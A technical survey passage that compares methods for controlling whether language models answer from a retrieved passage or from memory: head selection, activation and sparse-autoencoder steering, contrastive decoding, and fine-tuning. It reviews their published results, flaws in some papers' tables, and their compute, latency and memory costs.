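The head-level evidence comes mostly from models released in 2024 or earlier. The newest include Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) extended Ortu and colleagues' tests to Llama 3.1 8B. The September 2026 study by Fouilhé and colleagues included Qwen3 and Ministral-3, but it examined their internals with the logit lens, which does not separate one head from another. The question's wording strongly affected the study's results, so heads selected with a single wording may be specific to that wording.

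A developer who tries these methods on a current model will need new scores for its heads. The examples used to select heads should include real retrieved passages, several phrasings of each question and the application's answer format. Keeping only heads that help with every kind of context, as JuICE does, is safer. The developer should then test the chosen heads together, starting with one and adding more only while the results improve. Switching off the same number of random heads for comparison shows whether the selection matters or whether switching off any heads has the same effect.

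## Steering along a direction in the model's activations

Methods such as PH3 and JuICE have to select individual attention heads, and a head's role can change with the form of the context. Activation steering instead edits the residual stream, the running sum to which every head contributes, by moving it along one direction while the model runs. If a single direction controls the choice between context and memory, adjusting one number could make a contract assistant rely on the lease it is given or make a general assistant rely on its parametric memory.

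A direction is a vector with the same number of entries as the activation vector h. If u is a direction with norm 1, the dot product u · h gives the position of h along u. Steering along u changes this position.

### A learned setting for source choice

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on prompts that contained a false passage, a question and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to answer only from it. Each passage and question appeared with both instructions. For 95% of the passage-question pairs, the fine-tuned model answered correctly under both instructions.

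They then copied the outputs of attention layers 12 to 16 between two prompts that differed only in the instruction. This was enough to switch the answer, although the answer became visible only around layer 24. The model apparently selects the source before it retrieves the answer.

To find the direction, they froze the model and trained u at layer 16, so that copying the position along u from one prompt to its partner would switch the answer. After that they could drop the instruction and set the position directly:

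h′ = h + (c − u · h) u

The method moves every prompt's activation to the same position c along the direction u, with c = 6 for context and c = −6 for memory. For context, it adds 4u to an activation that starts at position 2 and 11u to one that starts at −5.

With the instruction removed and the position set this way, the fine-tuned model got 83% of pairs right. The ordinary instruct model got 73% right using the same direction, but did much worse with written instructions. The base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, got none right unless the prompt included worked examples.

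The setting worked best when the model could copy the answer from the context. In arithmetic, models handled a false statement about the final result better than one about an intermediate step. By the same logic, steering should help more with naming Equatorial Guinea's new capital than with working out that city's distance from the sea.

### Editing sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one meaning, so an edit to it disturbs little else. SpARE, from Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, uses these features to steer in either direction:

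1. Collect prompts in which the passage contradicts memory, and sort them by which answer the model gives.
2. Record every feature's strength at the last token of each prompt. Keep the features with the highest mutual information with the model's choice, meaning those whose strength best predicts it.
3. Divide these into context features and memory features, according to the group in which each is stronger on average.
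4. To steer towards memory, weaken the context features and strengthen the memory features. Do the reverse to steer towards context.

Let z_i be a feature's current strength, c_i its average strength when the model follows context, and m_i its average strength when the model follows memory. To steer toward memory, SpARE subtracts min(z_i, c_i) from each context feature and adds max(m_i − z_i, 0) to each memory feature. For example, it subtracts 2 from a context feature with z_i = 2 and c_i = 3, and adds 3 to a memory feature with z_i = 1 and m_i = 4. It then converts these changes back into activation space, multiplies them by a chosen coefficient and adds them to h in several middle layers.

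On NQ-Swap, the results for Llama 3 8B in percent were:

| Method | Memory answers, steered towards memory | Context answers, steered towards context |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 26.6 | 42.7 |
| CAD | 33.7 | 65.7 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 43.7 | 73.4 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 77.7 |

Worked examples that demonstrated the desired choice came within about 4 points of SpARE, whether the goal was to follow the context or memory. They were less reliable on MacNoise, which contains altered retrieved passages, where they lowered the share of answers that followed the context from 69.4% to 51.8%. SpARE raised that share to 92.2%.

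Zhao and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could detect from the middle layers whether a passage contradicted the model's memory. A developer could therefore steer only when there is a conflict, leaving other prompts unaffected. However, the report of the 2026 decree and the forged notice naming Bata would both trigger steering, since both contradict the model's memory.

SpARE selects many features by correlation, and some of them contribute little. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered with one feature at a time and found that some single features worked better than SpARE's whole set. Their method, KPI, strengthens a feature and records which other features become stronger. It keeps the features that many others activate, along with useful features in earlier layers. In Gemma 2 9B, it kept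 only eight features.

On NQ-Swap questions where the model had answered from memory, KPI switched Gemma to the context's answer 79.3% of the time, compared with 69.5% for SpARE. The rates were closer for Llama 3.1 8B, at 50.7% and 48.8%. Both methods need sparse autoencoders for the model being steered, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues found no suitable ones for models of 70 billion parameters or more.

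### Steering without an autoencoder

In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) ran 1,501 NQ-Swap questions through the model twice, once alone and once with the passage and an instruction to use it. They subtracted the average activation for the questions alone from the average with the passage and instruction to get a steering vector. While the model wrote its answer, they added twice this vector at every new token, in the layer that worked best on a validation set. Larger multiples made the text repetitive.

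ContextFocus only steers towards context. On ConFiQA's false passages, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer in these percentages of cases:

| Questions | Unmodified | Opinion-and-instruction prompt | ContextFocus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 35.3 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| Several facts, one false | 30.2 | 36.9 | 54.5 | 48.9 |
| Several facts, several false | 12.5 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 48.6 |

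A reworded prompt works as well as steering for single facts. Steering is more useful when the model has to combine statements, but adding the reworded prompt in those cases makes steering work less well.

CSKS is also called a steering method, but it changes the output scores instead of the activations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, fine-tuned one small model to follow the context and another to follow memory. At each token, the method adds the difference between their scores to those of a large model:

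z = z_large + α (z_context − z_memory)

CSKS favours context when α is positive and memory when α is negative. It runs two small models alongside the large one, and they must share its vocabulary. The method is designed for models of about 70 billion parameters, where plain contrastive decoding can fail. On two-choice questions with conflicts of varying difficulty, CSKS raised Llama 3 70B's weighted accuracy from 38.1 to 66.7, while CAD lowered it to 37.0. CSKS also worked on GPT-3.5 using only the scores of the top five tokens.

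### A direction from pairs of prompts

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, use a difference of averages to steer both ways. Their method, from October 2026, works as follows:

1. **Choose the questions.** Keep those that the model answers correctly by itself, including in four paraphrases, but answers falsely after reading a passage with a false answer.
2. **Run pairs of prompts.** The clean prompt is the question alone. The conflict prompt is the passage followed by the same question. Average the activations at the last token for each type of prompt, in every layer.
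3. **Choose the layer.** Compute the cosine similarity between the two averages, which measures how closely their directions match. Take the layer where it is lowest, leaving out the final layer, where the difference may only reflect the answer already chosen. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this was layer 10.
4. **Compute the vector.** Subtract the conflict average from the clean average in that layer: v = h̄_clean − h̄_conflict.
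5. **Steer.** Add a multiple of v at the last token of the prompt, in that layer only: h′ = h + αv. A positive α should favour memory and a negative one context. Validation data determine how large it should be.

Since h̄_conflict + v = h̄_clean, setting α to 1 moves the average activation for conflict prompts exactly to the average for prompts without a passage. In that layer, the model is then in roughly the state it would be in if the prompt had contained no passage. Setting α to −1 moves the activation equally far in the opposite direction, beyond the average for prompts with a conflicting passage.

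The vector might therefore represent the presence of any passage rather than specifically a conflict. Lou and colleagues tested this by also computing vectors from passages that agreed with memory and from irrelevant passages. These pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90. On ParaConflict, which supports false facts with fluent text, the vector from conflicting passages raised memory answers from 15.9% to 86.5%. The vector from irrelevant passages raised them to 74.0%, about four fifths of the gain. Steering towards context depended more on the conflict. On MacNoise, context answers rose from 27.4% to 44.5% with the conflict vector and to 34.0% with the irrelevant-passage vector.

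### Reading the comparison with other methods

Lou and colleagues compared their method with eight others on NQ-Swap and MacNoise. An answer counted only if it contained the wanted name and not the competing one. The table shows the results of seven of the methods on NQ-Swap, in percent:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, towards memory | Llama 3.1 8B, towards context | Gemma 2 9B, towards memory | Gemma 2 9B, towards context |
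|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.7 | 49.4 | 32.8 | 52.6 |
| ContextFocus | 44.6 | 56.8 | 45.2 | 58.1 |
| Minder and colleagues | 53.5 | 52.3 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| CSKS | 52.4 | 57.2 | 66.3 | 62.9 |
| CK-PLUG | 54.5 | 53.4 | 74.7 | 64.3 |
| PH3 | 48.3 | 52.4 | 61.5 | 54.3 |
| JuICE | 53.4 | 54.5 | 78.4 | 66.9 |
| SpARE | 58.7 | 52.7 | 77.3 | 68.3 |
| Lou and colleagues | 56.8 | 55.5 | 80.9 | 65.4 |

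The eighth method, IRCAN, reached 49.5% on Llama when steered towards memory.

On Llama, the new method raised memory answers by 23.1 points but context answers by only 6.1. The original table bolds the 55.5% as the best result, although ContextFocus and CSKS both scored higher. The method does not have the best Llama result in either direction on either dataset. It did better on Gemma and Mistral, where it had the highest share of memory answers on both datasets. Leads of one or two points are weak evidence, since a control with randomly split examples had a standard deviation of 2.6 to 2.8 points on NQ-Swap with Llama.

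The table also swaps the citations for PH3 and JuICE and credits CK-PLUG to the SpARE team. The scores are probably in the right rows, because JuICE beats PH3 in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and it also beat PH3 in most of the tests by Li, Chen and Tong. Still, anyone choosing between methods whose scores differ by only a few points should rerun them instead of relying on this ranking.

Another test suggests that the choice of where to edit needs tuning. Lou and colleagues normally edit the residual stream at the end of a layer. Editing it before the layer's feed-forward network raised Mistral's context answers from 60.2% to 71.1% and Llama's from 55.5% to 59.7%. In Gemma, the same change cut memory answers from 80.9% to 33.8%.

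### When nothing conflicts

A fixed setting also affects prompts that need no correction. Lou and colleagues measured this on questions without a conflicting passage, all of which the unmodified Llama model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell to these percentages:

| Dataset | Steered towards memory | Steered towards context |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 98.0 | 85.5 |
| MacNoise | 80.8 | 86.7 |
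| MemoTrap | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| CounterFact | 88.8 | 91.7 |

The losses from steering towards memory are more surprising. The model already had the right answer in memory, so steering that only changed the source it relied on should have preserved that answer. At least part of the loss must therefore come from damage to the model's ability to answer.

With a direction and coefficients chosen on NQ-Swap, steering towards context raised context answers on MacNoise by 7.1 points when the passage conflicted with memory, but lowered the score by 13.3 points when it did not. If q is the share of questions with a conflict, gains and losses balance when 7.1q = 13.3(1 − q), or q = 0.65. By this rough calculation, even where following the passage is always right, this setting improves results overall only if more than about 65% of the questions involve a conflict.

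More selective edits can reduce the damage. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested SpARE and KPI on NQ-Swap examples without a conflict. SpARE lowered Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 76.8%, while KPI lowered it only to 99.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 84.5% with SpARE and to 98.0% with KPI. CSKS also causes some damage, though milder. At α = 2, it lowered Qwen2.5 72B's average on parts of the MMLU knowledge test from 86.5% to 83.1%.

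*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik) attributes much of the harm from steering to changes in attention. A steering vector changes which earlier tokens the later layers attend to, and can draw attention away from the important ones. The paper's remedy restricts the edit so that attention to a small set of important tokens stays the same.

### Transfer to other tasks

Lou and colleagues' main claim is that a direction learned from simple factual conflicts also works on quite different tasks. Llama's results across factual datasets were uneven. The NQ-Swap direction raised memory answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact.

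A separate test of the steering strength gives higher figures. However, its selected coefficients for steering towards memory are 1.6 for ParaConflict and MacNoise, 2.8 for MemoTrap and 3.0 for CounterFact, although a single value from NQ-Swap was supposed to serve for all of them. The number of valid outputs also falls as the strength increases. If the published rates are shares of the valid outputs, as they appear to be, counting the invalid ones as failures changes the picture:

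| Dataset | Memory answers, unmodified | Steered, as published | Valid outputs when steered | Steered, invalid outputs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9% | 85.6% | 1,687 of 1,711 | 84% |
| MacNoise | 46.7% | 72.4% | 749 of 1,047 | 52% |
| MemoTrap | 67.0% | 85.6% | 465 of 624 | 64% |
| CounterFact | 36.1% | 48.1% | 1,565 of 2,160 | 35% |

On this reading, the gain on MacNoise shrinks from 26 points to 5, and the gains on MemoTrap and CounterFact disappear.

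The same direction also raised Llama's scores on seven more complex tests. The largest gain was on RGB, from 62% to 82%, but RGB gives credit for repeating false answers from retrieved passages, much as NQ-Swap does. On CRAG, which uses ordinary search results, the score rose from 23.7 to 25.8 on 500 questions, a gain that could be due to chance. Scores rose by 2 to 5 points on three tests of memory for long conversations, and by 0.4 and 1.4 points on two tests of following instructions.

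In the RGB examples that Lou and colleagues give, a positive α makes the model switch from the real winner of an election to the false one in the documents, although a positive α should favour memory. Either the sign convention changed or the vector had the opposite effect on these prompts.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested transfer more strictly in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* and found much less of it. They studied how a claim's authority affects whether a model believes it. In one pair of prompts, the first stated that the grass was definitely purple, and the second presented this as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5 7B followed the authoritative version 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time.

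They computed authority directions from prompts where the claim was true, so that the directions could not simply represent disagreement with memory. Then they tested directions from questions about colours on questions about what objects are made of, and the reverse. The percentages show how much of the difference between the authoritative and doubtful versions each set of directions accounted for:

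| Questions in the test | Directions from colours | Directions from materials |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 73.6% | 21.4% |
| Materials | 8.5% | 57.4% |

On materials, the imported directions did only slightly better than the strongest control, at 4.3%. These results are a reason to doubt that one direction controls source choice in every setting, especially since Lou and colleagues' clearest success outside factual datasets was on a task resembling NQ-Swap. They do not directly refute Lou and colleagues, who used a different direction and test.

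### Adding a vector and exchanging natural values

The percentages in the last table come from exchanging values between prompts, not from adding a vector. Let s be the authority direction, with length 1, and let z_high and z_low be the positions of two matched prompts along it. To give the doubtful prompt the authoritative prompt's value, Shih and colleagues compute

h′_low = h_low + (z_high − z_low) s

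They also make the reverse exchange and repeat both exchanges in eight layers. Each edit changes only the activation's position along s.

Suppose one prompt has position 2 and its partner 5, while another has position −1 and its partner 4. The three kinds of edit give these results:

| Edit | First prompt, starting at 2 | Second prompt, starting at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 4, as in ContextFocus or Lou and colleagues' method | 6 | 3 |
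| Set to 6, as in Minder and colleagues' method | 6 | 6 |
| Exchange with the partner | 5 | 4 |

Adding a vector can show that a direction can change the answer, but not that the unmodified model uses this direction to choose, because adding a large vector may produce activations that never occur naturally. Shih and colleagues had to add four times the average difference in activations between authoritative and doubtful prompts at a single layer to raise Qwen's belief in the rumour from 14% to 76%.

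An exchange uses only positions that the model reaches by itself. If the exchange changes the answer, the natural variation along that direction probably contributes to the model's choice. A weak effect does not rule out steering, since a larger shift along the direction might still change the answer.

Shih and colleagues summarize the two exchanges as gap closure:

[(p_low, exchanged − p_low) + (p_high − p_high, exchanged)] / (p_high − p_low)

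Here p is the share of answers that follow the context. If the exchanges raised 14% to 40% and lowered 90% to 64%, gap closure would be (0.26 + 0.26) / 0.76 = 68%. They report this value for Qwen on colours in their main test, with 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30% for OLMo 2 7B. Gap closure adds the changes from both exchanges, so a complete reversal would score 200%. At 68%, each exchange accounted for about a third of the difference on average, leaving most of the effect of authority unexplained.

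To separate the direction from the values along it, the team also kept the direction learned on materials but inserted values from colour prompts, which closed 68% of the gap. Both tasks apparently have a comparable scale from low to high authority, but it lies along a different direction in each.

A direction that represents authority well may still have no influence on the answer. With questions about states and questions about countries, a direction found in one group almost perfectly separated authoritative from doubtful prompts in the other. But exchanging values along that direction had an effect of at most 0.038 in any layer, while authority itself changed the models' behaviour by 0.45 to 0.49. Each exchange involved only one layer, so editing several layers together might have had a larger effect.

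A developer's safest course is to compute the direction from the application's own questions and documents. Comparing it with a vector computed from irrelevant passages shows how much of the effect comes from the mere presence of text. Before tuning the strength, it helps to try a small positive and a small negative coefficient on a few prompts to see which way each moves the answers. The tests should count empty and garbled outputs as failures and include questions where memory and context agree.

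## What each technique costs to set up and to run

Every technique has a tuning cost, incurred once before use, and an inference cost, incurred with every answer. Hagström and colleagues rate both for the seven techniques in CUB, on a scale from none to high with no numerical thresholds. The table below gives their ratings and adds an access column and rows, marked with an asterisk, for techniques CUB did not test. In the added rows, a "low" inference cost means at most about a tenth more computation per answer, and "mid" means up to one further run of the model.

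| Technique | Objective | Where it acts | Tuning cost | Inference cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prompt | Both | Prompt | Low | Low | Any API |
| Separate checking calls | Both | Prompt | None | High | Any API |
| Fine-tuning | Both | Parameters | High | Low | Weights |
| COIECD | Faithfulness | Output scores | Mid | Mid | Token scores |
| ACD | Robustness | Output scores | None | Mid | Token scores |
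| PH3 +context | Faithfulness | Attention heads | High | Low | Weights |
| PH3 +memory | Robustness | Attention heads | High | Low | Weights |
| CAD, AdaCAD* | Faithfulness | Output scores | None to low | Mid | Token scores |
| CK-PLUG* | Either, by setting | Output scores | Low | Mid | Token scores |
| Soft prompts (CARE)* | Both | Input vectors | High | Low | Weights |
| Preference training, reinforcement learning* | Depends on the training signal | Parameters | High | Low | Weights |
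| JuICE* | Either, by setting | Attention heads | Mid | Mid | Weights |
| Steering with one vector* | Either, by sign | Residual stream | Low | Low | Weights |
| Steering with sparse-autoencoder features* | Either, by setting | Residual stream | Mid; high without a ready-made autoencoder | Low | Weights |

"Both" means faithfulness to relevant context and robustness against irrelevant context, which is the only kind of robustness that CUB scores.

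A tuning cost of "none" means there are no settings to search for, but setup may still take work. The checking calls, for example, need written prompts for each task. ACD needs no tuning because it calculates its weight from the model's uncertainty. The tuned prompt is rated "low" because it requires a search over about 12 candidates, and COIECD is rated "mid" because it requires a search over two settings for each model. The COIECD search can take little compute because CUB scores only the first token of an answer. A developer can save the logits with and without the context once per question, then try every setting on the saved numbers without running the model again.

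Fine-tuning and PH3 require a lot of preparation but then need only one ordinary run per answer. The decoding methods need two runs per answer, and the checking calls need two to four.

Access to the model often limits the choice of technique before cost does. Prompts and checking calls work through any interface that accepts text. Contrastive decoding needs the model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, and software that can use them to choose the next token. Head edits and steering need the weights and software that can change the model's internal state during a run. Fine-tuning also normally needs the weights, unless the provider offers it as a service. Unlike an edited model, a fine-tuned model runs in ordinary serving software with no special code.

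### Counting operations

By a common approximation, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore performs about 14 billion operations per token. With a context of 1,000 tokens, a question of 20 and an answer of 10, it processes 1,030 tokens, which takes about 14.4 trillion operations. The approximation leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. For a typical model of this size, these add about 2% with 1,000 tokens of context, but with 100,000 tokens they would require more operations than the rest of the model combined.

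The next table shows total computation relative to an ordinary answer, for answers of 10 and 500 tokens. The figures for the checking calls are based on a one-token relevance label and a 40-token explanation, and exclude the instructions in each prompt.

| Procedure | 10-token answer | 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction of 50 extra tokens | 1.05 | 1.03 |
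| Fine-tuned model, removed heads or one steering vector | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contrastive decoding against the question alone | 1.03 | 1.34 |
| JuICE, with two full runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Two calls, after the judge rejects the document | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Three calls | 3.03 | 2.70 |
| Four calls | 4.08 | 4.05 |
| Three calls with a cached document | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| Four calls with a cached document | 1.17 | 2.08 |

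Contrastive decoding adds little computation for short answers because its second run omits the document and processes only the question and the answer, about 30 tokens in total. With a 500-token answer, the second run processes 520 extra tokens, a third of the ordinary total. In both cases, the model makes twice as many passes while writing, but the two passes for each token are independent and can run in parallel.

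This saving disappears when the second prompt also contains a document. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens that several decoding methods processed on question-answering tasks. CAD, AdaCAD and COIECD, which compare the full prompt with the question alone, processed 1.18 times as many as ordinary decoding. Two methods that kept a passage in the second prompt processed 2.00 and 2.01 times as many. One swapped in a passage from another question, and the other told the model to ignore the passage. The 1.18 is higher than the 1.03 in the table, most likely because the passages in this study were shorter. *Two Views, Two Strengths* combines both kinds of comparison, so it runs three prompts side by side and processes 3.1 times as many tokens.

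The checking procedure adds little computation when it rejects the document, because the second call then contains only the question. When it accepts the document, the model processes the same 1,000 tokens three or four times, unless the software caches them. A cache stores the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt so that later calls can reuse them. This works only if the prompts are identical up to that point, because each token's results depend on all the tokens before it. CUB's templates for judging relevance and faithfulness put different instructions before the document, so the calls could not share cached results for it. Moving the document to the top of every prompt would allow this and cut the computation for three calls from about 3 times that of an ordinary answer to about 1.1 times. The new order might make the judgements worse, so a developer would need to check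 them.

Prompting's "low" cost rating holds only for short prompts, and worked examples can make prompts long. Sixteen counterfactual examples, the most that Zhou and colleagues used, would add about 16,500 tokens if each had a 1,000-token passage. That would make every answer 17 times as expensive. Caching removes nearly all of this added cost because the examples are the same for every question.

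Another way to reduce computation is to use the more demanding method only when the simpler one has failed. The procedure in *Accept or Repair* first lets the model answer normally, and keeps the answer if its words occur in the passage. If they do not, the model answers without the passage and then tries up to two contrastive decoding methods. On average, the procedure processed 1.71 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. An accepted answer requires no extra tokens, while the ratios above imply that one needing both repairs requires about 4.4 times as many (1 + 0.18 + 1.18 + 2.01). A service that promises a maximum response time has to plan for the higher figure. Lee and colleagues also tested a version that replaces contrastive decoding with new answers to a stricter prompt. It processed 1.56 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding and repairs answers without token scores, so a developer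 could use it through an ordinary API.

### What the set-up costs in computation

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token: 2 to compute the output and 4 to work out how each parameter should change. For 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 examples of the length used here, a 7-billion-parameter model needs

6 × 7 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

This equals about 29,000 ordinary short answers. The other techniques need a search instead of training. The following comparison uses the same arithmetic and, for the head searches, assumes 200 test prompts and a model with 1,024 heads.

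| Set-up | Runs of the model | Equivalent in ordinary short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector from 1,501 questions, as in ContextFocus | Each question with and without its passage | 1,500 |
| Choice among 12 prompts on 198 questions, as in CUB | 2,376 | 2,400 |
| Head search with one-sentence contexts | 204,800 | 4,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | – | 29,000 |
| Head search with 1,000-token contexts | 204,800 | 200,000 |

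PH3's search needs a separate run for every head and prompt. This takes less compute than fine-tuning when the contexts are single sentences, as in CounterFact, but about seven times as much with realistic passages, which give more reliable labels. Both figures are upper estimates, because the software can reuse results from the layers below the head it is testing. JuICE avoids most of this computation, since its search with four examples takes only 8,192 runs for each kind of context.

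### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Fine-tuning is expensive once and then free, so it eventually becomes cheaper than any technique that adds computation to every answer. If T is the number of training tokens and s the number of tokens that fine-tuning saves per question, training has paid for itself after n questions:

n = 6T / 2s = 3T / s

A three-call procedure costs about two ordinary answers more than a fine-tuned model, or 2,060 tokens. With T at 10 million, the break-even comes after roughly 15,000 questions. It depends heavily on the alternative:

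| Alternative to fine-tuning | Tokens saved per question | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Three calls, short answers | 2,060 | 15,000 questions |
| Contrastive decoding, 500-token answers | 520 | 58,000 questions |
| Three calls with a cached document, short answers | 91 | 330,000 questions |
| Contrastive decoding, short answers | 30 | 1,000,000 questions |

T counts every token the model processes in training, so three passes over the same data triple the break-even point. LoRA lowers the break-even point by about a third because it doesn't require gradients for the frozen weights, which reduces the 6 operations to about 4.

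The calculation also assumes that the techniques work equally well and that computation is the only expense. The second assumption is badly wrong for a small project. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, would finish this training run in about an hour at 40% of its top speed, but someone also has to collect the documents, check the relevance labels, write the counterfactual passages and test the result. Suppose this work costs $1,000 and a GPU costs $2 an hour. At the same 40%, each question saves about 0.23 seconds of GPU time compared with three calls, worth about a hundredth of a cent. The break-even point then rises from 15,000 questions to nearly 8 million, so for most teams labour matters much more than the operation count.

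Most of these expenses recur with each new model. Memory answers, head labels, steering vectors and decoding settings are specific to one model, and a prompt needs at least a new test. A team that replaces its model every six months has to break even within that time. If the break-even point is 15,000 questions, the team needs about 80 questions a day.

Comparing techniques also takes compute and money. CUB's experiments took about 900 GPU hours, which Hagström and colleagues do not break down by technique. They report about 63 hours per model: 14 for CounterFact, 28 for Natural Questions and 21 for DRUID. These figures match the total if the hours for the two 32-billion-parameter models are multiplied by four, since each ran on four GPUs. The experiments through commercial APIs cost about $120 for Command A and $110 for the two GPT-4.1 models together, and covered only the ordinary prompts,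 the tuned prompts and the checking calls. A team with a few hundred test questions and one or two candidate models would spend far less.

### Measured delays

Operation counts are a poor measure of how long a user waits. Because the model writes its answer one token at a time, an extra pass for each new token can slow generation considerably even if the pass adds few operations.

Several papers have timed these techniques. *CoCoLex* (2025) measured contrastive decoding on legal documents, and *SFAD* (2026) compared the speed of three contrastive methods with that of a faster one. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) compared steering with two-pass decoding on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) presents COBRAS, a form of steering that recalculates its edit for each token from a stored collection of activations.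 The table gives times relative to unmodified decoding, including the figure Choi and colleagues reported for soft prompts.

| Method | Source of the measurement | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Addition to four layers | *Rethinking Visual Neglect* | 0.95 |
| COBRAS steering | *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* | 1.07–1.32 |
| Soft prompts (CARE) | Choi and colleagues | 1.11 |
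| CAD, AdaCAD and COIECD | *SFAD* | 1.22–1.92 |
| CAD and AdaCAD | *CoCoLex* | 1.71–1.77 |
| VCD and PAI, two-pass methods | *Rethinking Visual Neglect* | 1.89–1.90 |
| Three prompts side by side | *Two Views, Two Strengths* | 3.1 |
| CODE, another two-pass method | *Rethinking Visual Neglect* | 3.81 |

Simple steering adds no measurable delay. The 0.95 ratio comes from 28.1 milliseconds per token against 29.7, a difference well within the variation between runs. COBRAS added a 32% delay with its full collection of activations. With a quarter of the collection and fewer calculation steps, the delay fell to 7%, but COBRAS lost 1.8 points on a test of truthful answers. Preparing COBRAS took 9.6 seconds with artificial activations, which excludes the time needed to run a model and record real ones.

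Contrastive decoding usually takes 1.7 to 1.9 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, close to the time for two successive passes. CODE, one of the methods timed on LLaVA-1.5, took 3.8 times as long. Running both passes as one batch could in principle avoid most of the delay, because a GPU writing a single answer spends much of its time loading the model's weights, and two passes can share that work. But the three prompts in *Two Views, Two Strengths* ran as one batch and still took 3.1 times as long, probably because the GPU was already processing many questions at once and had no spare capacity. Developers should therefore measure the delay under the expected load, because a test with one user may show a much shorter delay.

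The two passes can also run on separate GPUs, as they did in *CoCoA* (2025), which adjusts the strength of the contrast using three signals from the model. CAD took 1.23 seconds, AdaCAD 1.24 and CoCoA 1.63, so the choice of formula can add a third to the delay. The paper gives these as times per token, but they are more likely times per answer, because that would be extremely slow per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. The comparison omits ordinary decoding, so the total overhead is unknown.

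Some designs are more efficient. *REAL* (2026), a method for conflicts in questions about images, kept the delay within 1.3 times the ordinary level. *SFAD* ran 2.48 times as fast as ordinary decoding by building on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This requires preparing and hosting a second model.

Operation counts can be very misleading. Zhang and colleagues estimated that even the most complex version of Context-Fidelity Boosting, which tracks attention to each word of the document, added less than 0.01% to the operations per step. Yet it took 10.39 seconds per news summary, compared with 1.38 for the static version and 3.22 for COIECD. Reading out the attention weights at every step probably prevents the use of fast attention code. Zhang and colleagues also estimated that CAD adds about 49 million operations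 per step. One further pass through a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 billion by the rule above, so their estimate must leave out CAD's second pass.

Each checking call has to wait for the previous one, so the calls cannot run in parallel. CUB reports no times for them. The nearest measurement comes from *CC-VQA* (2026), which analyses conflicts in several steps before it answers questions about images. It took 8.94 seconds per question, including 4.99 seconds for the analysis. The paper also gives 616 seconds per 1,000 questions, or 0.62 seconds each, presumably because the hardware was then handling many questions at once. A user would notice the 8.94 seconds, while the 0.62 seconds determines how many GPUs a service needs.

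### GPU memory

A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes of GPU memory at the usual 2 bytes per parameter. Stored intermediate results add about half a megabyte per token in a typical older model of this size, so 1,030 tokens need about 0.5 gigabytes. For a short answer, contrastive decoding against the question alone stores results for 30 more tokens, which takes negligible memory. But if the two passes run on separate GPUs, each GPU needs its own copy of the weights.

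Full fine-tuning requires far more memory because it also stores gradients and other running values for each parameter. At a common 16 bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 gigabytes, more than a single A100 holds. LoRA stores those extra values only for the small matrices it adds, so a model of that size usually fits on one GPU. Steering methods need memory for recorded activations during preparation. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports GPU memory separately for preparation and for use, along with running time, delay and how much the delay varies over five trials. A team could compare techniques on its own hardware by recording the same figures for each one.

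## The techniques measured side by side

Papers that introduce a technique usually test it in conditions that suit it. CUB tests seven techniques on the same items and, with one exception, uses the same tuning procedure for each, so it is the best basis for comparing them. The table below shows how many points each technique added to or subtracted from BCU, averaged over the models Hagström and colleagues tested it on. It omits gold CounterFact items, where no average moved by more than about two points, and irrelevant DRUID items, because there are only 17.

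| Technique | Models | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | NQ, gold | NQ, conflicting | NQ, irrelevant | DRUID, gold | DRUID, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prompt | 11 | +51 | −5 | +1 | 0 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Separate checking calls | 6 | +4 | +24 | −4 | −8 | +23 | −7 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | +22 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +6 | +1 | −19 |
| PH3 +context | 6 | +35 | −34 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +8 |
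| PH3 +memory | 6 | −19 | 0 | −9 | −9 | 0 | −18 | −1 |
| COIECD | 8 | −4 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
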